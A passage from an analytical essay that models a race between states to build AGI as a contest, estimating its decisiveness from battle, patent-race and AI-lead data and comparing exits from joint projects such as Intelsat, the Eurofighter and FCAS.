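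Rotte and Schmidt also used this collection to estimate how much each factor contributes to an attacker's success. From the average force ratio of about 2.2 to 1, an increase of 1 in the ratio raises the attacker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If that chance is near even, this corresponds to an r of roughly 0.45. An advantage in leadership adds 45 points, and advantages in morale and intelligence add 26 or 27 each. Technology has no statistically significant effect.

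So the value of r depends on what the observer counts as effort. Someone who can count only soldiers will attribute the effects of good leadership to luck, and will see battles as less decisive than someone who can also judge the generals. A government comparing AI programs by their budgets and chips would be like the observer who counts only soldiers. A fairly low r might be right for its purposes, even if the better program nearly always wins.

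### When effort depends on the expected result

A regression that takes effort as given is biased, because contestants choose their effort partly according to their chances of winning. In the equilibrium of a Tullock contest with r up to 1, two states of unequal capability spend the same amount, so r could not be inferred from their spending. The bias can be just as bad when spending varies. If an army half as good as its enemy always brings twice as many soldiers, each side wins half the battles and the number of soldiers appears to make no difference.

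The bias can also make a contest look too decisive. A losing army may hold back its reserves or withdraw, and its recorded effort is then low because it lost. Jia and Skaperdas mention that military experts commonly believe an army usually can't go on fighting after losing more than half its soldiers. They add that a side certain of victory may ease off, which lowers the estimate of decisiveness. These adjustments should matter less in large battles, where both sides commit most of their forces before they know how the fighting will go.

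The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes one side's effort but is otherwise unrelated to the result. A flooded road that delayed one army's reinforcements might qualify. The 2009 estimates account for differences between armies and between wars but not for this problem, so neither value of r is a reliable causal estimate.

The same work also used a more general formula, with a parameter that is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form, which is the Tullock formula. For the seventeenth-century battles the parameter estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is some evidence that the Tullock formula is the right one to fit. The records from the Second World War can't be used to test this because they contain only ratios.

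Elsewhere the rival formulas are very hard to tell apart. Jia and Skaperdas report that two closely related formulas fitted the 1986 baseball season almost equally well. They also cite a survey which concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic amount of data. Formulas that agree on past contests can still give different predictions for larger ones, and spending in an AGI race could be far beyond anything in these samples.

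### Races to discover something

A race to build AGI has more in common with a patent race than with a battle, but direct estimates of r for research are hard to find. As of 2011, Jia and Skaperdas knew of very little empirical work on contests of any kind. An indirect way to estimate r is to derive it from a model of research. Baye and Hoppe, whose research tournament gave r = 1, also modelled a patent race in which the first firm to make a discovery wins. Each firm's spending determines its discovery rate, which is its chance of succeeding in the next short period. If that rate is proportional to spending raised to some power, and the firms hardly discount the future, the race is a Tullock contest and r is that power.

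This means that a single laboratory could measure r. If doubling a laboratory's spending makes discoveries come 62% faster, r is 0.7, because 2 to the power 0.7 is about 1.62. Baye and Hoppe assume that returns to spending don't increase, so r is at most 1.

But their race ends with one discovery, and AGI may need several in succession. The next table shows how much the number of discoveries matters. It assumes that doubling effort doubles the discovery rate, that each step takes a random amount of time, and that neither side learns from the other.

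| Steps needed | Chance that the side with twice the effort finishes first | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 79% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 94% | 3.9 |

Luck tends to even out over many steps, in wars as in other contests, so the side that puts in more effort wins more reliably. With r = 0.70 in a single battle, a side with twice as many soldiers wins 62% of the time. If the war goes to whoever wins most of nine such battles, and the ratio of soldiers stays the same, the larger side wins the war 77% of the time, as it would in a single contest with r of about 1.8.

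The result changes if both sides learn how to take a step as soon as either has taken it. They then begin each new step tied, so only the last step decides the race, and r falls back to 1 however many steps there are. Whether an AGI race is moderately or extremely decisive could therefore depend on how quickly knowledge spreads between the programs.

### Leads and lags in AI

Leads among AI companies have been short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into a Capabilities Index. The lead on this index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson reported in May 2026 that models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, lag by about four months.

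Two companies with equal effective effort would each win half the time at any r, so frequent changes of lead would be expected between well-matched rivals even in an extremely decisive contest. They therefore don't show that the contest is close to a coin toss. With equal efforts, the numerator and denominator of the formula for r are both zero, so the formula can't determine r. To learn anything about r, one would have to know how much effort went into each model and how often the company with more effort came out ahead.

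Even with that information, 17 changes of lead would be too few to estimate r precisely. If each one counted as a contest in which one side made twice the effort of the other, the margin of error for an r of 1 would be about 1.5 on either side. Leading an index is also not the same as winning the prize. Companies decide when to release a model, and a seven-week lead matters a great deal if someone reaches AGI during it, but very little before then.

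States would also compete under different conditions from companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no AGI race between states was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had open weights. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Companies thus compete while knowledge spreads among them, and a race between states would probably restrict that spread. By the reasoning about successive steps, the restriction would make a race between states more decisive than the one between companies.

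The lag of open-weight models limits how far a state can fall behind, as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. Turning a four-month lead into odds again requires a value for decisiveness, and both values used here are assumed, not measured. With Gan's value, at which each month of lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08, a four-month lead gives a 58% chance of beating a rival. Doubling that decisiveness raises the chance to 65%.

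A comparison of national computing power has the same limitation. Suppose one country had five times as much as another and used it equally well. It would win 76% of the time with the r of 0.70 from the seventeenth-century battles, and 99.6% of the time with the r of 3.42 from the Second World War. Computing power is also only one input. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may look at the same evidence and disagree about which is ahead.

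A proper estimate for states would need a series of AI milestones, the dates each country's developers reached them, and the computing power and staff each country had used by then. The countries would have to be working largely apart, as they would after one of them left a joint project. The estimate would also need changes in effort unrelated to expected success. Export controls on chips might provide such changes, although governments impose them partly because of what they think the rival will achieve.

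No such record exists, and if one did, it would leave out secret programs. For now it is probably more practical to measure the parts separately: how much faster AI research goes with more computing, and how long a new method stays exclusive to the laboratory that found it. Good data on both would at least show whether 1 or 4 was the better guess for r.

### Does the first state win everything?

The prize spread is large if the first state to reach AGI can dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who dispute this view, describe the reasoning behind it. Large numbers of AGI systems working together could greatly speed up economic growth and technological progress, and a country far ahead in both would also be far ahead militarily. If the systems improved AI itself, the lead might widen on its own. The argument concludes that the leader would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom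 called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. W would then be enormous, and L would be close to zero or negative, because the loser would live under the winner's control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first is enough to dominate a rival. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The outcome then depends on how far ahead the leader is when it tries to use its advantage.

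Short lags in AI therefore point to a smaller prize spread, unless progress speeds up. A rival four months behind would be 15 levels behind only if the leader gained a level about every eight days. That pace would be extraordinary, but some researchers expect something like it. Rendall and colleagues cite MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think it likely that continued scaling of AI would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a four-month lead equals about 40 months of ordinary progress.

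AI researchers are divided. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, more than half gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These are forecasts, not measurements, but they mean a government can't dismiss a large D just because today's leads are short.

### What the winner could do with its lead

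W depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into other kinds of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured. Robotics is advancing more slowly than AI, which limits how fast factories can expand.

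The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Even if AGI designs an excellent swarm of drones, people still have to build the factories, set up production and reorganise the armed forces around it, which involves thousands of decisions and many conflicting interests. A rival could use this time to catch up. The argument is weaker if AGI also runs the factories and makes most of the decisions, as supporters of a large D expect.

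A rival might also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles before the leader could use its advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states in an AGI race to consider both. The threat of such attacks lowers W, because the winner would have to spend heavily on defence and might lose much of what it had built. If an attack started a war, it would lower L as well.

Rapid self-improvement is the most likely route to a decisive lead, but it also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. A state that reached superintelligence first and then lost control of it would win nothing, and its rivals would probably fare no better. The prospect of a very fast takeoff therefore raises D by less than it would if control were assured.

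Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their doubts in a table of payoffs. In the version that represents the racers' view, a state that races alone gets 4 (W) and the one that holds back gets 0 (L). To reflect the doubts, they reduce W to 3 and leave L unchanged. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. Even so, several of the doubts, such as the ease of catching up, suggest that the loser would do better than 0, and raising L as well would reduce the spread further.

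### What the loser would keep

Catching up often takes fewer resources than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner, who argue that additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader needs more resources for each further advance than a follower needs to reach the same point. This raises L, as does the possibility of copying or stealing the leader's models. The effect would be smaller if AI began to discover much more efficient ways of training AI, because the leader could then extend its lead without facing the same diminishing returns.

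Nuclear weapons may do even more to protect a loser. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a richer country could turn its wealth into a larger army and conquer a poorer one, but this no longer works against an opponent that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. By Fearon's argument, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let the winner safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

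AGI would remove that protection only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same time. Thousands of parts would have to work as planned, with no chance of a realistic test, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. Even a perfect missile defence could fail against weapons that don't arrive by missile, such as nuclear torpedoes or devices smuggled in beforehand. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems would probably disable them only for a time.

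Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at judging what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at judging how humans might defeat them. They argue that a threat that is hard to imagine need not be improbable. This is a fair reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but his argument rests mainly on the lack of information and the impossibility of testing, which greater intelligence would not fully overcome. A leader about to risk nuclear retaliation would also want stronger assurance than the mere possibility that their AI had found a way around these obstacles.

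Deterrence protects a loser's survival but not everything it values. Fearon expects serious disputes between nuclear powers to become tests of which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war, and a loser might give way on matters it cares less about. It could also lose markets and influence. A nuclear power's L is therefore probably well above the payoff from total defeat, but could still be far below W.

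The protection is also unequal. Of the nine founders in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI proposal, only the United States and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons. A country such as Germany or Japan relies on American weapons, so in a race against the United States it would be competing with the ally that protects it. The contest model gives both states the same L, but in such a race a non-nuclear member might have more to lose than the United States.

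The size of the spread depends on the winner's intentions. Most of the published debate is about the United States and China, and much of the fear of losing comes from the idea that an authoritarian state would impose its system on others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the view that liberal democracies would be less likely to abuse a decisive advantage and might mostly leave other countries alone. If so, a member that lost to its democratic former partners would have a higher payoff from losing, L, than one that lost to a hostile power, and the spread in a race between allies would be smaller than the debate about China suggests.

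The economic benefits of AGI might also reach the loser. Rendall and colleagues note that rapid growth could ease tensions and remove much of the scarcity that countries fight over. Cheaper medicines and energy would help a country without AGI if the winner was willing to sell them. But some of the harm would spread too. Fearon's main worry about AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction and undermine trust in governments. If these dangers appeared whoever won, they would lower W and L by similar amounts and leave D about the same.

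### Acting on beliefs about the prize

A state decides whether to leave based on how large it believes the spread is, and leaders may believe it is much larger than the evidence supports. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever it can really do. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a state could attack because it fears that a rival will soon be capable of one.

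For a state that has left a joint project, the spread therefore depends partly on its rival's beliefs. If the rival thinks that losing means subjugation, it has more reason to sabotage or attack the leading program, and W falls. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that states would do this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly, which is also when the leader would be closest to winning the prize.

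## Joint technology projects that members left or stayed in

No government has had to decide whether to leave a joint AGI project, but governments have often built other expensive technologies together, and some have left to build them alone. Members of the satellite organisation Intelsat set up separate systems without giving up their membership. France left a European fighter project in 1985 and built its own aircraft. A later plan by France, Germany and Spain to build a fighter together collapsed in June 2026. The prizes were much smaller than AGI would be, and nobody has measured the decisiveness, r, of these contests. But the records show what shares the members had, how well they could manage alone and how their partners reacted.

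### Intelsat: a share that followed use

Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to own a global network of communications satellites. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, which depended on expected use of the network. The members estimated this use from international telephone traffic, but the estimate favoured the United States because it also counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. The American share could fall as more countries joined, but not below 50.5%.

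The allies had some protection because, as Forethought explains, fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes beyond the American ones, so at least one European country had to agree. The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough. In the model's terms, their solo program was worth little more than L, so they accepted the terms they could get.

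They also obtained a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim agreements last as long as possible. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in 1973. Each member's investment share matched its percentage of all use of the network, subject to a small minimum. Members contributed capital and earned returns in proportion to their shares. Votes on the governing board followed the part of a member's share that came from international and similar traffic, but nobody could cast more than 40% of the votes. Members recalculated the shares regularly, and the new figures applied to voting from the next annual meeting.

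A member whose traffic grew therefore got a larger share without having to threaten anyone. The fixed share in the contest model doesn't adjust like this, and neither would the 52% that the United States would hold under the Intelsat for AGI proposal. But Intelsat's shares followed use of the satellites, so a country could become much better at building them and gain no votes unless it also made more calls.

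### Building a second system without leaving

During the negotiations for the permanent treaty, the United States wanted members to promise not to set up, join or use any other satellite system for international public traffic. A group led by France wanted to allow regional systems. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) reports that these countries thought too few contracts went to companies outside the United States and feared that a monopoly would reduce their control over their own communications.

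The compromise let members build separate systems after consulting Intelsat. For a domestic system, the only issue was whether it would interfere technically with Intelsat's satellites. For an international one, the members also considered whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". They had six months to give their findings, which were only recommendations under the 1971 agreement. Systems used solely for national security were exempt. A member could leave Intelsat altogether with just three months' notice.

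Many members used the procedure. Intelsat cleared an American maritime system, Marisat, in 1974. Twenty-two countries proposed a European network in 1979, and Indonesia and four of its neighbours won approval for a regional one the same year. In 1980 Intelsat also approved the Arab League's system and Algeria's plan to use Intersputnik, Intelsat's Soviet rival. Schwartz reports that Intelsat found no significant harm in any of these cases.

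Intelsat based each member's share on its traffic, which made this kind of partial exit easy. If a member accounted for 10% of the traffic and moved a third of that to its own satellites, its share would fall to about 6.9%, and its future contributions would fall too. It would keep access to the global network and a vote on how to run it. In the contest model, a state either stays or leaves completely.

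Separate systems had also become cheaper. In the early 1960s, engineers thought a global network might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits. In 1965, Intelsat's first satellite succeeded in an orbit that kept it above the same point on the Earth, and a global network then needed only three. The joint project's technical advance therefore made its members' outside options more valuable. Something similar could happen with AGI if the joint project found a much cheaper way to train models and its members learned how to use it.

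The United States eventually changed sides in November 1984, when President Reagan decided that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest. Five American companies had already applied to run their own. American demand for advanced services seemed to have outgrown what Intelsat offered. Intelsat also charged every user the same price for the same type of service, which suited countries with little traffic better than heavy users. The United States, its largest member, therefore had the most to gain from going outside Intelsat, even though its investment share matched its use. The American government still kept the new systems off the public telephone network to protect Intelsat.

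Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites in the 1980s and to fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, so no single system won the whole market. Intelsat's members stayed together until they privatised it in 2001.

### France and the Eurofighter

In 1983, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began planning a fighter together. Differences over the specification had ended an earlier European attempt in 1981. France wanted a fairly light aircraft that could also fly from carriers, while Britain and West Germany wanted a heavier one designed mainly for air combat. France also wanted a French engine, the leading design role for its manufacturer Dassault, and close to half of the work.

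On 2 August 1985, in Turin, Britain, West Germany and Italy agreed to go ahead without France. Spain stayed out at first but joined in September despite French pressure. The four countries divided the work according to how many aircraft each planned to buy. Britain and West Germany each planned to buy 250 and took 33% of the work, while Italy took 21% and Spain 13%. Under this rule, France could have received half of the work only by ordering as many aircraft as the other four combined.

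France was strong enough to build a fighter without its former partners. Dassault, which had designed the Mirage fighters, flew a demonstrator of its new aircraft, the Rafale, in July 1986, less than a year after the split. The Rafale entered service in 2001 and the Eurofighter in 2003.

Working alone doesn't seem to have cost France much more per aircraft. In 2011, British auditors put Britain's bill for developing and buying 160 Eurofighters at £20.2 billion, or about £126 million each. French official figures from 2013 put the Rafale program at €45.9 billion for 286 aircraft, or about €160 million each. That is roughly a tenth more than the British figure, which comes to about €145 million at the 2011 exchange rate. The comparison is crude because the figures use different years' prices and may not cover the same items, and the French one includes a carrier version. The Eurofighter partners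 also gave up some of the savings from sharing by running four assembly lines, one in each country.

The Eurofighter and the Rafale divided the market. By 2026 the Eurofighter partners had built 611 Eurofighters and Dassault had built 316 Rafales. Austria, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Kuwait bought the Eurofighter, Egypt and India bought the Rafale, and Qatar bought both. The Rafale won no export order until 2015.

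These numbers can be used to estimate roughly what share of the work would have kept France in the project. Suppose a joint fighter had sold 927 aircraft, as many as the Rafale and the Eurofighter did separately. France built 34% of that total by itself, so a smaller share of the joint work would have given its industry less to do than the Rafale has. An equal fifth would have been far too little, while the half that France wanted was more than it needed on this measure. The calculation ignores French taxpayers, who had to pay for a whole development program instead of part of one. A joint fighter might also have been cheaper and sold better, with one more partner to share the cost.

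The other four stayed together, although Germany tried to leave in the early 1990s. Reunification was expensive, and the defence minister, Volker Rühe, wanted a cheaper and lighter aircraft. He found that earlier governments had agreed to penalties that made withdrawal very costly, and many German jobs depended on the project. Germany settled for a cheaper version of the Eurofighter and a smaller order. The penalties worked like the cost of leaving, c, in the contest model, except that they also gave Germany a reason to stay and bargain for changes to the project.

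### The Future Combat Air System

France and Germany tried again in 2017 with the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which was to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter around 2040. Spain joined in 2019 on equal terms. The plan combined a new fighter with drones and a data network called the combat cloud. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*, a Romanian report based on Euronews, gives an estimated cost of €80 billion to €100 billion. Dassault was to lead the work on the fighter, while Airbus, the main aircraft manufacturer in Germany and Spain, was to lead the work on the drones.

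The two companies could not agree on what leading meant. Dassault wanted to be the main manufacturer and said it could build a fighter "from A to Z", while Airbus wanted a more balanced partnership. They also argued about who would own the technology and how to divide the revenue. According to Antena 3, the German broadcaster ZDF reported that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information. A company that hands over such knowledge strengthens a possible future competitor, which in the model lowers the company's own capability ratio, k. A member that thinks the project may fail therefore has a good reason to share as little as possible.

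The governments also disagreed about what they needed. In February 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz pointed out that France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany currently did not. Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026) also reports that President Macron's office replied that these needs had been part of the project from the start. If Germany could accept the French requirements in 2017, those requirements can't fully explain why the project failed nine years later. Airbus offered to support two separate fighters if its customers wanted them, which made the quarrel with Dassault worse.

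Merz told Macron on 6 June 2026 that the two countries should give up the joint fighter, and the news became public two days later. The drones and the combat cloud may continue. The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS* estimates that the partners had committed about €3.4 billion to research by then, without building a demonstrator that could fly. It also argues that Germany and Airbus had prepared their exit while blaming France. The newsletter openly takes the French side, and it would have been sensible for either country to plan for the talks failing.

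France has decided to develop its own fighter. As of mid-November 2026, Germany had not chosen a replacement. Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace* (2026) describes two options for Germany. It could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), through which Britain, Italy and Japan plan to have a fighter in about 2035, or start a new project, probably with Sweden. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has promised to choose between them by the end of March 2027. Spain has no fighter project either and will probably follow Germany, because both depend on Airbus.

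Germany is not considering a purely national fighter. Pistorius believes that German industry could not build one alone, according to 24 Chasa's *Германия иска алтернатива до март 2027 г. на прекратената програма за изтребители*, a Bulgarian report based on the German news agency DPA. Britain offered Germany a place in GCAP in October, but Pistorius has to find out whether German entry would delay the aircraft by more than the current members would accept. Libertad Digital reports that German officials prefer a new project because the GCAP members have already divided the work, which would leave a newcomer with poor terms. A new aircraft would arrive several years later. Shares fixed early can therefore keep new members out, even when everyone might gain from letting them in.

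Companies in the former partner countries acted before the decision. Aviation Week's *Spanish Industry Follows Germans In Post-FCAS Teaming* (2026) reports that Spanish companies joined together, as German ones had done, to press their government for a new fighter program. Existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026, and *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) reports that companies in both countries want public money to continue. Germany and Spain have stayed together so far, but they have no project.

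### What the model explains

The table compares the main choices. "Share" means the share of votes or investment in Intelsat, and the share of the work in the fighter projects.

| Member | Share on offer | Able to build alone? | What it did | The other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European countries in Intelsat, 1964 | Minority, tied to expected use | No | Joined on American terms | Stayed together |
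| United States in Intelsat, 1984 | Largest, tied to use, with votes capped at 40% | Yes | Stayed and allowed separate systems | Stayed together |
| France in the Eurofighter project, 1985 | Probably well below half, without sole leadership | Yes | Left and built the Rafale | Stayed together |
| France in FCAS, 2026 | One of three equal shares, with the lead on the fighter | Probably | Began a national fighter | Still aligned, without a project |
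| Germany in FCAS, 2026 | One of three equal shares | No, according to its defence minister | Ended the joint fighter and looked for new partners | France went its own way |

Members that could build the technology alone did so or, in the American case, let their companies do it. Those that could not build it alone joined a project or looked for another one. The model predicts this pattern if the weak members' solo programs are worth little more than L.

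The model also explains why equal shares were a problem in FCAS. With three members holding equal shares, r = 1, and L and G at zero, a state should leave if it is more than about 1.9 times as capable as each partner and expects them to split up. If it expects them to combine their strengths, the threshold is about 2.7. Nobody has measured Dassault's lead over German and Spanish industry in fighter design, but Dassault's claim that it could build the whole aircraft and Pistorius's admission that German industry could not suggest that the lead is large.

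Still, Germany proposed ending the project. In the model, a weak member with an equal share should be the last to want this, because it has the most to lose from a contest. But in the model the only alternative to staying is a solo program, whereas Germany's alternative was a different group of partners. If a state can join another group, its capability alone is a poor guide to how much leaving is worth to it. A weak member of a joint AGI project might likewise leave to join a rival, perhaps bringing knowledge that the rival lacks.

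France left the joint European fighter project in 1985 even though the other four countries would compete against it together, and its exit was not a failure. The four pooled their money and built almost twice as many aircraft as France, but many buyers still chose the French Rafale. In a contest that divides the market, a member that leaves can do well with a third of it.

### What the model misses

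The governments wanted particular kinds of work for their own companies, not just money. A country that makes wings for thirty years may lose the ability to design a fighter, so a share of the production does not replace a share of the design. Members can divide production hours in any proportion, but only one company can have the final say on a design. If two countries both insist on that role, no division of the work will satisfy both, even when the joint project is worth far more than two separate ones. One could pay the other to give way, but the government that accepted would struggle to explain to voters why it had sold the future of its aircraft industry. Joint AGI projects would face the same problem over who controls the training of the model.

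Prestige and independence also matter. A French fighter carries part of France's nuclear deterrent, and a government may refuse to depend on a partner for that on any terms. France would want this independence even if its aircraft sold badly, so it's better to count it as a benefit of the solo program whoever wins than as an extra reward for winning, like the enjoyment of winning in laboratory contests.

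Differing military needs fit the model more easily, because they reduce the cooperation gain, G. But the formula divides this loss among the members according to their shares. In FCAS, Germany would have helped pay for carrier equipment it had no use for, while the aircraft would have been much less useful to France without that equipment.

These cases are too few and too similar to test the model. Two of the three involve France and the same French company, and all three appear here because members left or built something separate. Britain, Germany and Italy had earlier built the Tornado combat aircraft together without such a split. A proper test would include projects like the Tornado and check whether their strong members had equally good reasons to leave.

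The consequences of losing were also mild. France, Britain and Germany remained allies throughout, and a country whose fighter sold poorly could still equip its air force with a good one. If the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, a failed solo program would be much worse than a disappointing fighter, and partners might respond to an exit by doing more than building a competing product.

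The sales figures also cannot provide an estimate of r. Dassault built about half as many aircraft as the Eurofighter partners, but no one knows how much effective effort either side made.
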